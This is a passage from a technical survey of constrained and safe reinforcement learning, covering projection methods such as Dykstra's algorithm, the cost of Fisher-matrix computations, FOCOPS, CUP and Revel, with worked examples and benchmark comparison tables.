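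Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by adding back what it subtracted at a half-space in the previous cycle before it projects onto that half-space again. In the example, the first cycle still ends at (−1, 0), but the next two end at (−0.5, 0) and (−0.25, 0), and the sequence converges to (0, 0). Vestini and Kempf (*Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, 2025) point out that if the algorithm is stopped early, the current point may violate some constraints.

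Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Dykstra's algorithm* that the algorithm can also stall, with the point staying still for an arbitrarily long time while the stored corrections change. For half-spaces, the corrections change by a constant amount in each cycle, so Vestini and Kempf calculate how many cycles of the stall remain and skip them. In their two-dimensional test, this removed 14 cycles.

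These cycles add little computation even for a large network. With KL distance, the algorithm computes H⁻¹a once for each constraint. After that, each projection only multiplies and adds vectors of length d.

When no policy in the trust region satisfies every constraint, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, instead handle all the constraints together with a quadratic program. It finds the smallest change of weights, measured by H, that meets all the linearised constraints. Before solving it, they relax any constraint whose boundary lies outside the trust region until that boundary just touches the region's edge, which stops a badly violated constraint from dominating the update. If the solution still falls outside the trust region, they shorten it. With a single constraint, this method is the same as CPO's recovery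 step.

The usual alternative is to pick one violated constraint per update and reduce only that violation. On simulated walking robots with several constraints, Kim and colleagues' full algorithm needed 1.93 times fewer steps to satisfy them all than the next best method. They prove that their correction reaches a safe policy in a finite number of updates, but the proof assumes that the constraints are convex in the weights, so it shares the weakness in PCPO's theory.

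Other researchers changed the trust region or the optimiser. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) adds a term for each constraint to the KL divergence that defines the trust region. If the algorithm could solve the resulting problem exactly, a policy that started safe would stay safe. The practical version uses approximations and keeps a CPO-style recovery step for when they fail.

*Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO). The algorithm splits the task into smaller problems and uses a KL projection for each constraint set (Frontiers Journals' summary, 2026). On a new set of simulated robot tasks, Safe Constrained Isaac Gym, it earned more reward than existing algorithms while satisfying several constraints. It saves computation by using only first derivatives,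 so it never has to solve a system of equations with H.

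## What projection costs in the weight space of a neural network

Cao and colleagues describe projection in the full weight space as generally impractical for large neural policies because the number of weights d is large and the derivatives of the constraint functions are usually unavailable. But once an algorithm has the constraint gradient a and the violation b, projection takes little arithmetic even when d is large. Projecting a point v onto the linearised constraint takes about 6d operations, two per weight for each of aᵀv, ‖a‖² and the final subtraction. With a million weights, that is 6 million operations, or a few milliseconds on a laptop. Computing a gradient takes roughly 6 operations per weight for every state in the batch, so with 50,000 states it needs about 50,000 times as much arithmetic as the projection.

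Extra constraints make little difference to this because, as in Rosen's method, the size of the system to solve depends on the number of constraints, not the number of weights. The same is true when each constraint has a curvature term, as in the projection that Cao and colleagues set out to approximate.

The heavy computation comes from measuring distance with the Fisher matrix H, estimating the constraint gradient without derivatives, and the shape of the true safe set. The table gives some of the numbers for two networks. The smaller network has the shape Yang and colleagues used in their point-mass tasks, with 9 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 2 outputs.

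| | 9-64-32-2 network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2,786 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations to project onto a half-space | 17,000 | 6 million |
| Memory for H, at 4 bytes per entry | 31 MB | 4 TB |
| Operations to factorise H | 7 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Evaluations to estimate a by finite differences | 2,787 | 1,000,001 |

### Storing and factorising the Fisher matrix

H has d² entries. To compute H⁻¹a directly, an algorithm would factorise H into triangular matrices, which takes about d³/3 operations. This takes well under a second for the smaller network, but with a million weights it would take almost four days on a computer that does a trillion operations per second. The algorithm would have to repeat the factorisation at every update because the policy changes.

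The exact calculation is therefore realistic for small networks. Filling in the matrix takes longer than factorising it, but with 50,000 states and two outputs, the smaller network needs only about 1.6 × 10¹² operations for this step, which takes seconds or minutes. The largest network in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which played Atari games, had 33,500 weights. Its H would occupy 4.5 GB, close to the size at which direct calculation is no longer worthwhile.

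### Solving for H⁻¹a without storing H

The conjugate gradient method starts from x = 0 and improves x until Hx is close to a. It keeps a residual r = a − Hx, which is the part of a that x doesn't yet account for, and a search direction p. Both start equal to a. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Compute Hp.
2. Move x by αp, where α = rᵀr / pᵀHp, and subtract αHp from r.
3. Set the next direction to the new r plus β times the old p, where β is the new rᵀr divided by the old one.

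The method stores four vectors of length d, or 16 MB for a million weights. Let H be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let a = (1, 1), as in the worked example for PCPO. The first iteration gives x = (0.4, 0.4), and the second gives the exact solution of Hx = a, which is (0.25, 1).

An algorithm can compute the product Hp without building H. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* writes H as the average over states of JᵀMJ, where J lists how each output of the network changes with each weight, and M is a small matrix that depends only on the action distribution. The algorithm computes how the outputs would change if the weights moved along p, multiplies those changes by M, and backpropagates the result through the network. One product takes about as much computation as one gradient.

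Ten iterations therefore take about as much computation as ten gradients, and these products would take up over 90% of the computation in a simple implementation. The paper computes them using only 10% of the states, so all ten take about as long as one gradient. The rougher estimate of H does little harm because H is used only to measure distance.

A projection method has to repeat the conjugate gradient solve. Achiam and colleagues solve once for the reward gradient and once for each constraint gradient, so a policy with three constraints needs four solves, or 40 matrix-vector products at ten iterations each. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that even the unconstrained algorithm remains computationally demanding with conjugate gradients, because the computation grows with policy size, batch size and the number of iterations, and the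 line search adds further evaluations of the policy.

### How many iterations are enough

In exact arithmetic the method finishes after at most d iterations, which is no help when d is a million. What matters is the error after 10 or 20. The standard bound depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of H to the smallest. It is large when some weight changes affect the policy much more than others. Carson, Liesen and Strakoš (2022), in *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples*, give the bound as

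error after k iterations / initial error ≤ 2 · ((√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1))ᵏ,

where the size of an error e is √(eᵀHe).

If κ is 10,000, the fraction in brackets is 99/101, or about 0.98. The right-hand side is 1.64 after 10 iterations and 1.34 after 20. The ratio starts at 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any progress at either point. The bound first drops below 1 at iteration 35 and reaches 1% at iteration 265. If κ is 100, the bound reaches 1% at iteration 27.

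Shewchuk's *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain* (1994) shows that the number of conjugate gradient iterations grows with the square root of κ. Steepest descent, which follows the residual at every step, needs a number proportional to κ, or up to about 23,000 in the example with κ = 10,000.

The bound is a worst case, and a large condition number doesn't always mean slow convergence. If H has only three distinct eigenvalues, such as 1, 100 and 10,000, the method finishes in three iterations. Carson and colleagues emphasise that the method adapts to the positions of all the eigenvalues, while the bound uses only the smallest and largest. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) calls the bound potentially very pessimistic and gives a second one that excludes the few largest eigenvalues but adds one iteration for each. If five eigenvalues are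 near 10,000 and the rest lie between 1 and 100, the second bound guarantees an error of about 10% after 20 iterations, while the first still gives no guarantee.

To explain why PCPO's KL version violated the constraint in the traffic-light task, Grid, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with 20 iterations instead of the 10 they had used for every algorithm and task. They tracked the condition number of H and the error in H⁻¹a. H was ill-conditioned throughout, and the version with 20 iterations had a smaller error and satisfied the constraint better. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* reports that using more than 10 iterations did not make the policy improve faster, but both results can be right, because an imprecise reward step still raises the reward, only less efficiently, while an imprecise correction can leave the policy unsafe.

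### What an inaccurate solution does to a projection

It is not obvious why a poor estimate of H⁻¹a should lead to violations. Let x be the estimate and c the amount by which the proposed step exceeds the linearised limit. PCPO subtracts xc/(aᵀx) from the step, which lowers the predicted cost by exactly c whatever x is. So the update still lands on the linearised boundary, as long as the code uses the same estimates throughout.

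This error makes the correction larger than necessary. If the conjugate gradient solution has a relative error e, the KL divergence of the correction is 1/(1 − e²) times the smallest possible. In the two-weight example, one iteration gives x = (0.4, 0.4), with e = 0.6, so the divergence is 1.56 times the minimum. An error of 10% increases the divergence by about 1%, and an error of 95% multiplies it by about 10. Larger corrections move the policy further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate, which probably explains the extra violations in Grid.

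After one iteration, x always points along a, so PCPO's Euclidean projection is the same as its KL projection with the solver stopped at that point, which is the least accurate case. For κ = 10,000, a Euclidean correction can cause up to 2,500 times the divergence of the KL correction. Yang and colleagues found that the Euclidean version often satisfied the constraint better, so typical cases must be much milder, or other errors must matter more.

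The Grid policy had 156 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and 4 outputs, which implies about 2,850 weights. Its Fisher matrix H would fit in 33 MB, so Yang and colleagues could have factorised it. That would have avoided the error from solving iteratively, but not the error from estimating H with a limited batch.

A limited batch can make H impossible to invert, because each state adds at most one independent direction per output. In the test where Yang and colleagues cut the batch to 500 time steps, a network with two outputs would have an H of rank at most 1,000. With 2,786 weights, H would then measure no change in the policy along at least 1,786 independent directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number to every diagonal entry. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the added number is 0.01, the condition number is at most 101, and 10 iterations guarantee an error below about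 27%. However, damping makes the distance a mixture of KL and Euclidean distance, and the distance is entirely Euclidean in the directions where H measures no change.

### Cheaper approximations of H

A preconditioner, an approximation of H that is easy to invert, can also speed up the solver. The solver uses it to rescale the problem so that the eigenvalues lie closer together. The simplest preconditioner keeps only the diagonal of H. Shewchuk says it is often mediocre. In a two-variable example, it lowers the condition number only from 3.5 to 2.8. But Shewchuk also reports general agreement that large problems should nearly always use some preconditioner.

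An algorithm can also replace H with a simpler matrix and skip the iterations. *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (Wu, Mansimov and colleagues, 2017) treats each layer of the network separately. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the derivatives with respect to its outputs. The layer's block of H is the average of a combination of a part from each vector. Wu and colleagues average the two parts separately, as if they were uncorrelated, and then combine the averages.

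This leaves two small matrices per layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has 10¹² entries, and the small matrices have a million each. The inverse of the combination is the combination of the two inverses, so the algorithm only has to factorise the small matrices, which takes under a billion operations instead of the 3 × 10¹⁷ needed for the exact block. It also keeps a running average of both matrices across updates, so it can use small batches.

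Wu and colleagues' method, ACKTR, needed only 10% to 25% more computation per update than ordinary gradient methods. On the same hardware, they had to give the trust region baseline a smaller Atari network because of its conjugate gradient loop. The smaller network put that baseline at a disadvantage, and it learned only two of six games in 10 million time steps. On four of the games, A2C, a first-order method, needed 2.7 to 5.3 times as many episodes as ACKTR to reach human performance. These Atari figures average only two random seeds.

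Wu and colleagues did not include safety constraints, but their approximation should work in a projection. If the reward step and the projection use the same approximate matrix, the approximation doesn't change where training stops, as with the matching projection of Thomas and colleagues. It does make the estimate of how much the policy has changed less accurate. An algorithm can check the actual change afterwards by measuring the KL divergence on the batch, as CPO's line search does.

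### Getting the constraint gradient

Everything so far assumes that the algorithm already has the constraint gradient a. If the constraint is a differentiable function of the network's outputs, such as a torque limit in a given state, one backward pass computes a exactly. If the constraint is on an expected cost over rollouts, CPO can estimate a from a single batch, as long as the policy is stochastic and the cost is a sum over time steps.

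Cao and colleagues assume neither, and can only measure c(θ) by running their deterministic controller. The standard way to estimate a gradient from measurements alone is to use finite differences. This method evaluates c at the current weights, changes one weight by a small amount ε, evaluates c again, and divides the difference by ε. Doing this for all d weights takes d + 1 evaluations.

Suppose a robot takes 20 steps per second and each evaluation uses 50,000 steps, the batch size in PCPO's point-mass tasks. CPO's estimate takes one batch, or about 42 minutes. Finite differences for the 2,786-weight network take 81 days per update. A simulator shortens this, but the number of evaluations still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

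Noise makes the finite-difference estimate of the gradient less accurate. If each measured cost return has a standard error of 0.5 and ε is 0.01, each entry of the gradient has a standard error of about 71. A larger ε reduces the noise but makes the difference a worse approximation of the slope. In a simulator, running both policies with the same random numbers cancels much of the noise. On real hardware, each of the 2,786 altered policies may also be unsafe to run.

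Testing fewer directions gives only part of the gradient. Fifty random directions capture, on average, 50/2,786 of its squared length, or 1.8%. For a million weights, the share would be 0.005%. Random directions are therefore a poor basis for a projection. Cao and colleagues instead restrict the search to updates recently proposed during training.

### One condition for every state

A limit on expected cost gives one constraint gradient, whereas a state-wise limit gives one for every state. When sensor readings are continuous, a practical method can check only a finite number of states.

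Cao and colleagues illustrate this in a small regression problem where the network's output must stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for all inputs from −3 to 3. They enforce the limit only at 64 evenly spaced inputs, about 0.095 apart, so the output can still exceed it between them. The function their network learns to imitate has a slope of up to 11. An output that steep could rise by 11 × 0.048, or about 0.5, by the midpoint between two checked inputs. A finer grid or a limit on the slope would reduce this possible excess.

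Finer grids are practical with one input but not with many. A grid with 64 points per input has 4,096 points for two inputs and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for the nine inputs of the point-mass robot. Storing the constraint gradients also becomes difficult, since they take up 16 GB with 4,096 states and a million weights. If the projection uses H, each of these gradients needs its own conjugate gradient solve.

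The alternatives are to average over states, as θ-projection does, or to check only the states the robot is likely to visit, but neither protects every state.

### The shape of the safe set

Even with exact gradients for every state and unlimited time to handle H, an algorithm would be projecting onto an approximation of the safe set, because the true set of safe weights has no simple shape.

Consider a policy with two hidden units,

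π(x) = v₁ · relu(w₁x) + v₂ · relu(w₂x),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1, and let π(x) be the correction it makes, so its next position is x − π(x). Call the policy safe if it always brings the vehicle within 0.5 of the centre.

With (w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1), one unit handles positive x and the other handles negative x. Together they give π(x) = x, which returns the vehicle exactly to the centre. The weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) swap the two units, so they also give π(x) = x. The safe set is not convex, because the midpoint of these two safe settings, (0, 0, 0, 0), is unsafe. It gives π(x) = 0, so a vehicle that starts at x = 1 never steers and stays there.

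Every network with hidden layers has this symmetry. The units in layers of 64 and 32 can be arranged in 64! × 32! orders, or more than 10¹²⁴, without changing the policy. But these equivalent networks are usually far apart in weight space, so a small training step won't move the weights from one to another.

The local shape matters more. For positive x, the example policy is w₁v₁x, which is safe when w₁v₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5. As with the earlier policy u = θ₂θ₁s, two safe settings such as (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) can have an unsafe midpoint. Here, though, a continuous curve of safe weights connects them, with one weight growing as the other shrinks.

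Whether a linearised step stays safe depends on which way the boundary curves. In this example, the product w₁v₁ must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. At the lower limit, with w₁ = v₁ = √0.5, a step along the boundary's tangent adds t to one weight and subtracts t from the other. The product becomes 0.5 − t², which is unsafe. The same step from the upper limit, with w₁ = v₁ = √1.5, gives 1.5 − t², which is safe. The step therefore fails at the lower limit, even though the region where w₁v₁ is at least 0.5 is convex for positive weights, and it is safe at the upper limit, which is the boundary that makes the safe set non-convex.

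Convexity matters for finding the nearest safe point and for proofs like PCPO's that rely on projection never increasing distances, but it doesn't by itself make a linearised step safe. In both cases above, the error is t², so a step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that linearisation is accurate enough when steps are short. The quadratic scaling doesn't help when a policy needs a long correction, or when its nearest safe weights lie across an unsafe region.

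### Why exact projection is hard in general

An algorithm that could solve every non-convex projection problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, could also solve every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

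One of them is subset sum. Given a list of whole numbers, say 3, 5, 8 and 13, do some of them add up to a target, say 18? Let xᵢ be 1 if the i-th number is included and 0 if it isn't, write S = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ + 13x₄, and define

c(x) = x₁²(1 − x₁)² + x₂²(1 − x₂)² + x₃²(1 − x₃)² + x₄²(1 − x₄)² + (S − 18)².

No term can be negative, so c(x) ≤ 0 requires every term to be zero. This happens only when each xᵢ is 0 or 1 and the numbers with xᵢ = 1 add up to 18. The set contains one point, (0, 1, 0, 1), which stands for 5 + 13, so projecting any starting point onto the set would give the answer. A fast projection method for all sets of this kind would therefore also solve subset sum quickly for longer lists.

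The same construction shows that checking a neural network can be equally hard. Take inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

f(x) = Σᵢ [relu(xᵢ) − relu(2xᵢ − 1)] + relu(S − 18) + relu(18 − S).

Each bracket rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as xᵢ goes from 0 to 1, so it is zero only at the two ends. The last two terms add up to the distance between S and 18. The output is therefore positive everywhere except at a solution of the subset sum problem, where it is zero. If an action is safe when it is positive, the network is safe in every state exactly when no subset adds up to 18. For a list of n numbers, the network needs only one hidden layer of 2n + 2 units. An exact projection onto the weights that are safe in every state would require at least checking that the resulting weights are safe, and even that check is intractable in the worst case.

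These results are for the hardest cases, and real policies may be easier. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are active, so one can check it region by region. A network with 96 hidden units has 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) on-off patterns, but most of them can't occur. With nine inputs, the 64 units of the first layer divide the states into at most about 33 billion regions. That is still a lot of computation for one check, and a projection needs many checks. Checking individual actions also isn't enough if safety depends on where a sequence of actions leads.

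A limit on expected cost avoids this problem because it can be tested by sampling. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the error of the estimate, regardless of the number of weights or states. This helps explain why methods for large networks usually limit average cost.

### Steps that avoid projection

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, stays inside a convex set without projecting onto it. At each step it replaces the objective with its linear approximation and finds the point z in the set where that approximation is highest. It then moves part of the way from the current point towards z. Because the set is convex and contains both points, it also contains every point between them.

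For example, take the objective −(x − 3)² − (y − 1)² and the constraint x + y ≤ 2 from the description of Rosen's method, and add the constraints x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. At (0, 0) the gradient is (6, 2). A linear function over a triangle is highest at a corner, and 6x + 2y is highest at (2, 0). The objective rises all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the algorithm moves to (2, 0), which is the optimum. With other starting points or objectives, it may zigzag between corners and converge slowly.

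How much computation Frank–Wolfe saves over projection depends on the constraint set. If the constraint limits the sum of the singular values of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, projection has to compute all 1,000 singular values, which takes billions of operations. Frank–Wolfe needs only the largest singular value and its singular vectors. Repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector can find these, and each multiplication takes about 2 million operations. For a single half-space, Frank–Wolfe saves nothing because projection is already trivial. Its linear problem may also have no solution, because a half-space is unbounded and the linear approximation can increase without limit.

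The set therefore has to be bounded, for example by a trust region. Maximising a linear reward over the intersection of a half-space and a KL trust region is the problem CPO solves at each update. CPO can be seen as taking a full Frank–Wolfe step, which its line search shortens if necessary, but it still needs H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a. An algorithm could instead use a box, which limits the change in each weight to a fixed amount. With one cost constraint, it could find the best point, at a corner or on an edge of the box, by little more than sorting the weights, without H. However, the box treats all weights alike, so it doesn't limit how much the policy changes.

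Frank–Wolfe still needs a safe starting point and a description of the safe set, including a and b from rollouts. Its guarantee that intermediate points are safe also depends on the safe set being convex. In the steering example, moving halfway from (1, 1, −1, −1) to the equally safe (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives the vehicle that never steers.

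## Solving for the policy first and fitting the weights afterwards, 2020 to 2026

CPO and PCPO need the Fisher matrix H because they search for the next set of weights directly. An algorithm can instead first find the best safe action probabilities in each state, without regard to the weights, and then train the network towards them with ordinary gradient steps. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) applied this idea to cost limits in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, does not need to solve a system of equations with H.

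### A target policy in closed form

FOCOPS starts from the same surrogate problem as CPO but solves it over all possible policies, including those the network can't represent. The problem is then convex without linearisation, because the reward and cost terms are linear in the action probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them.

Let λ be the multiplier for the trust region and ν the multiplier for the cost limit. For fixed multipliers, the problem splits into a separate one for each state s, which is to choose the action probabilities π that maximise

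E[A(s, u) − νA_C(s, u)] − λ KL(π, π_old),

where A is the reward advantage and A_C the cost advantage. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

π*(u|s) = π_old(u|s) · exp((A(s, u) − νA_C(s, u)) / λ) / Z(s).

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target policy π* makes an action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds ν times its cost advantage.

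For example, suppose that under the old policy a robot drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5, and driving slowly has advantages of −1 and −0.5. With λ = 1 and ν = 0, the robot drives fast 88% of the time under the target policy. Raising ν to 1 lowers this to 73%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to 27%. A larger λ keeps the target closer to the old policy. With λ = 4 and ν = 0, the robot drives fast 62% of the time.

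Finding the exact multipliers requires Z(s), which for a continuous action is an integral over every possible action. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by fixing λ in advance and adjusting ν after each batch of rollouts:

ν ← ν + α(J_C − h), kept between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The best λ tested was 1.5, and other values reduced performance by 7.4% on average. Removing the upper limit on ν reduced performance by only 0.3%.

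Apart from the maximum, this is the update rule of Lagrangian training, so ν can again lag behind a violation. The exact rule also includes the predicted change in cost from the old policy to the target policy. Zhang and colleagues set this term to zero because the two policies are close. ν therefore depends only on the cost of policies that have already run.

### Fitting the network

The second step trains the network policy π_θ to minimise its average KL divergence from the target. Substituting the formula for π* gives, in each state,

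KL(π_θ, π*) = KL(π_θ, π_old) − E[A(s, u) − νA_C(s, u)] / λ + log Z(s),

where the average is over the network's actions. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is zero and the algorithm never has to compute Z(s). It can estimate the gradient of the other terms from small samples of the rollouts, with one backward pass per step.

Multiplying the loss by −λ shows that training maximises the reward advantage minus ν times the cost advantage, with a penalty on KL divergence. So FOCOPS is in practice a Lagrangian method with a particular way of keeping the new policy near the old one. It also keeps the two policies close by leaving out any state where the divergence from the old policy exceeds δ, and by stopping the fitting when the average divergence exceeds δ.

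The paper's safety bound has the same form as CPO's but applies to the target policy with exact multipliers. The fitted network can violate the constraint even when the target satisfies it. Suppose the robot is equally often in an empty corridor and near people, but its network can't distinguish the two. In the corridor, the reward advantage is 1 for driving fast and −1 for driving slowly, and speed doesn't affect the cost. Near people, the cost advantage is 1 for driving fast and −1 for driving slowly, and speed doesn't affect the reward. The old policy drives fast half the time in both places. With λ = 1 and ν = 0.5, the target drives fast 88% of the time in the corridor and 27% of the time near people. The network has to use the same probability in both places, and the best fit is 62%.

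With γ = 0.99, the surrogate predicts that the target would lower the cost return by 23 and that the fitted network would raise it by 12. If the old policy was exactly at its cost limit, only the target stays within it. A real network can usually distinguish such states, but it still uses the same weights for all of them and is trained for a limited number of gradient steps, so some mismatch with the target is likely.

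CPO's line search would reject this update. FOCOPS could check the surrogate cost in the same way with data it already has, but the published algorithm checks only the KL divergence.

### Constrained Update Projection

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from PCPO's, follows PCPO in taking a reward step and then projecting. Its algorithm, CUP, carries out both steps by gradient descent on a network, so it has no ideal target that the network might fail to represent.

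They object that CPO and PCPO replace a non-convex problem with linear and quadratic approximations, without a theory of how much error this introduces. They also object to the computation needed for products with H⁻¹. CUP's reward step maximises

E[A] − α√KL,

where KL is the average divergence from the old policy and α sets the size of the penalty. The projection step then looks for the network policy closest to the result that satisfies

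predicted cost return + β√KL ≤ h.

The term β√KL is a safety margin that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. CUP solves the projection by minimising the distance to the intermediate policy plus ν times the predicted violation, and it adjusts ν with the same rule as FOCOPS. It recalculates the gradient after every small step, so it doesn't rely on one linear approximation for the whole update. But it still predicts costs from the states that the old policy visited, a source of error it shares with CPO.

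The theoretical contribution is a set of bounds that cover generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to estimate advantages from rollouts. GAE combines observed rewards with a critic's predictions, and a parameter between 0 and 1, written ω here, controls how far ahead it uses observed rewards. Setting ω = 0 gives CPO's bound.

The paper presents the new bounds as a refinement, but they are not generally tighter. Simplifying the formula shows that the coefficient of the error term is

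(1 − ω)(1 + γω(n − 1))

times CPO's, where n is the number of possible states. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.95, this factor is below 1 only if there are at most 21 states. With 1,000 states it is 47, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states. The bounds do connect the theory to the estimator that people use, but they give no useful limit on a robot's cost.

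The paper's bound on constraint violation, as printed, also fails when β = 0. The permitted overshoot is proportional to β, so the bound allows none at β = 0, but setting β to 0 also removes the safety margin. In the earlier example of two successive risks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected cost is p₁p₂. If the old policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the limit is 0.35, CPO's surrogate predicts a cost of exactly 0.35 for (0.6, 0.6), but the true cost is 0.36. The policy therefore satisfies CUP's constraint with β = 0 and still exceeds the limit.

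### Projecting a network onto a verifiable program

FOCOPS can lose safety when it fits a network to a safe target. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, instead fit a safe program to the network. Their method, Revel, runs a formal verifier during training but never on the network. Tools available at the time had failed to verify any of the networks from their experiments within half an hour.

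Revel's policy has three parts: a neural network, a simple program called the shield, and a set of states called an invariant. The invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the shield keeps the system inside it, even under the worst behaviour a model of the environment allows. At each time step, Revel checks whether the network's proposed action could lead outside the invariant. If it could, the shield chooses the action instead. The combined policy is therefore safe whatever the network's weights are.

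Revel repeats three steps during training. It first trains a network to imitate the current shield, so that both start with the same behaviour. It then improves the network by policy gradient, keeping the shield and the invariant fixed. Finally, it projects the combined policy onto the set of verifiable programs, which produces a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible.

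Revel's shields are piecewise linear programs that divide the states into regions and use a linear controller in each, so they have far fewer parameters than a network. Computing the whole set of safe controllers is still generally intractable, so Revel certifies only a box of parameters around the current controller. It takes a gradient step towards the network's behaviour and clips each parameter to the box. It also tries splitting regions in two to imitate the network more closely.

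Suppose a cart at position x has to stay between −1 and 1. Each time step moves it by u plus a disturbance of at most 0.1, and the shield is u = −kx. The next position is at most |1 − k| + 0.1 from the centre, so one calculation shows that the whole box of k values from 0.5 to 1.5 is safe. If a gradient step moves k from 1 to 1.7, projection returns it to 1.5. The verifier can then certify a new box around 1.5, which lets the next step move k closer to 1.9, the largest safe value.

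Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control problems, including a pendulum, obstacle avoidance and adaptive cruise control. CPO violated the safety rule in eight of them, averaging 673 violations per run in cruise control and 9,906 on the pendulum. CPO limits only the average cost, so some violations were to be expected. Revel performed better than CPO on four problems and slightly worse on two. It also outperformed a version of Revel with a fixed shield on four problems, which suggests that updating the shield is worthwhile.

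Verification took a lot of time. Shields took up 87% of Revel's training time, except on the two problems with the simplest safety rules. On one noisy two-dimensional navigation problem, shield updates took about seven hours and network updates took 16 minutes. The method also needs an initial safe shield and a worst-case model of the environment, and the researchers built both by hand. The proof does not apply if the real robot can behave in a way that the model rules out.

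### FOCOPS and CUP in their own tests

Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots with speed limits, using ten random seeds. They set each limit at half the speed an unconstrained agent reached. The table gives average return, with average cost in brackets.

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,291 (98.8) | 1,830 (102.8) |
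| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,141 (151.5) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,167 (80.4) | 1,434 (81.3) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 3,953 (15.8) | 471 (18.9) | 4,530 (18.6) |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 20.3 (23.9) | 29.7 (24.7) | 31.9 (25.3) |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 1,040 (78.1) | 2,074 (81.7) | 2,486 (81.3) |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on every robot, but CPO was the only one of the three methods to keep its average cost below the limit on all six. FOCOPS slightly exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. On the Circle tasks from the CPO paper, with a limit of 50, both methods kept their average cost at or below the limit. FOCOPS earned a reward of 966 with the ant, compared with 391 for CPO, and 1,106 with the humanoid, compared with 671.

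Yang, Ji and colleagues ran a similar comparison for CUP that included PCPO, also with ten seeds.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,030 (120.8) | 91 (174.8) | 1,663 (101.3) | 1,744 (99.1) |
| Hopper | 83 | 876 (76.6) | 215 (36.6) | 1,688 (102.3) | 2,026 (80.0) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8 (42.1) | 37.7 (74.4) | 28.2 (26.5) | 33.4 (23.3) |
| Humanoid | 20 | 327 (26.1) | 962 (48.7) | 543 (20.0) | 1,067 (19.9) |
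| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 238 (43.6) | 525 (50.8) | 713 (47.7) | 769 (48.2) |

CUP stayed within the limit on all five tasks and had the highest return among the methods that did. PCPO exceeded the limit on four of the tasks, a much worse result than in its own paper.

The two tables give very different scores for the same algorithms on nearly the same task. On the humanoid with a limit of about 20, CPO scored 3,953 in the first table and 327 in the second, and FOCOPS scored 4,530 and 543. Differences in implementation, settings or training length therefore affect the scores more than the choice of algorithm does. The new method did best in both papers, but this is weak evidence when the baselines vary this much.

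### Comparisons in 2026

A comparison is fairer when every method uses the same code library. Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe to compare their own algorithm, CSPO, with eleven others on nine tasks, with five seeds, 10 million time steps and a cost limit of 25. These are some of the final returns, with costs in brackets.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Point robot moving to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
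| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 6,497 (18.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 6,213 (18.3) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PCPO | 1,729 (18.5) | 4,706 (14.7) | 19.8 (27.1) |

CPO performs similarly to PPO-Lagrangian, with lower costs on the walking robots and a higher cost on the navigation task. PCPO performs clearly worse. On the ant, it used less of its cost allowance than CPO and earned little more than half the return. This is probably because its projection cancels much of the reward step, as in the earlier worked example.

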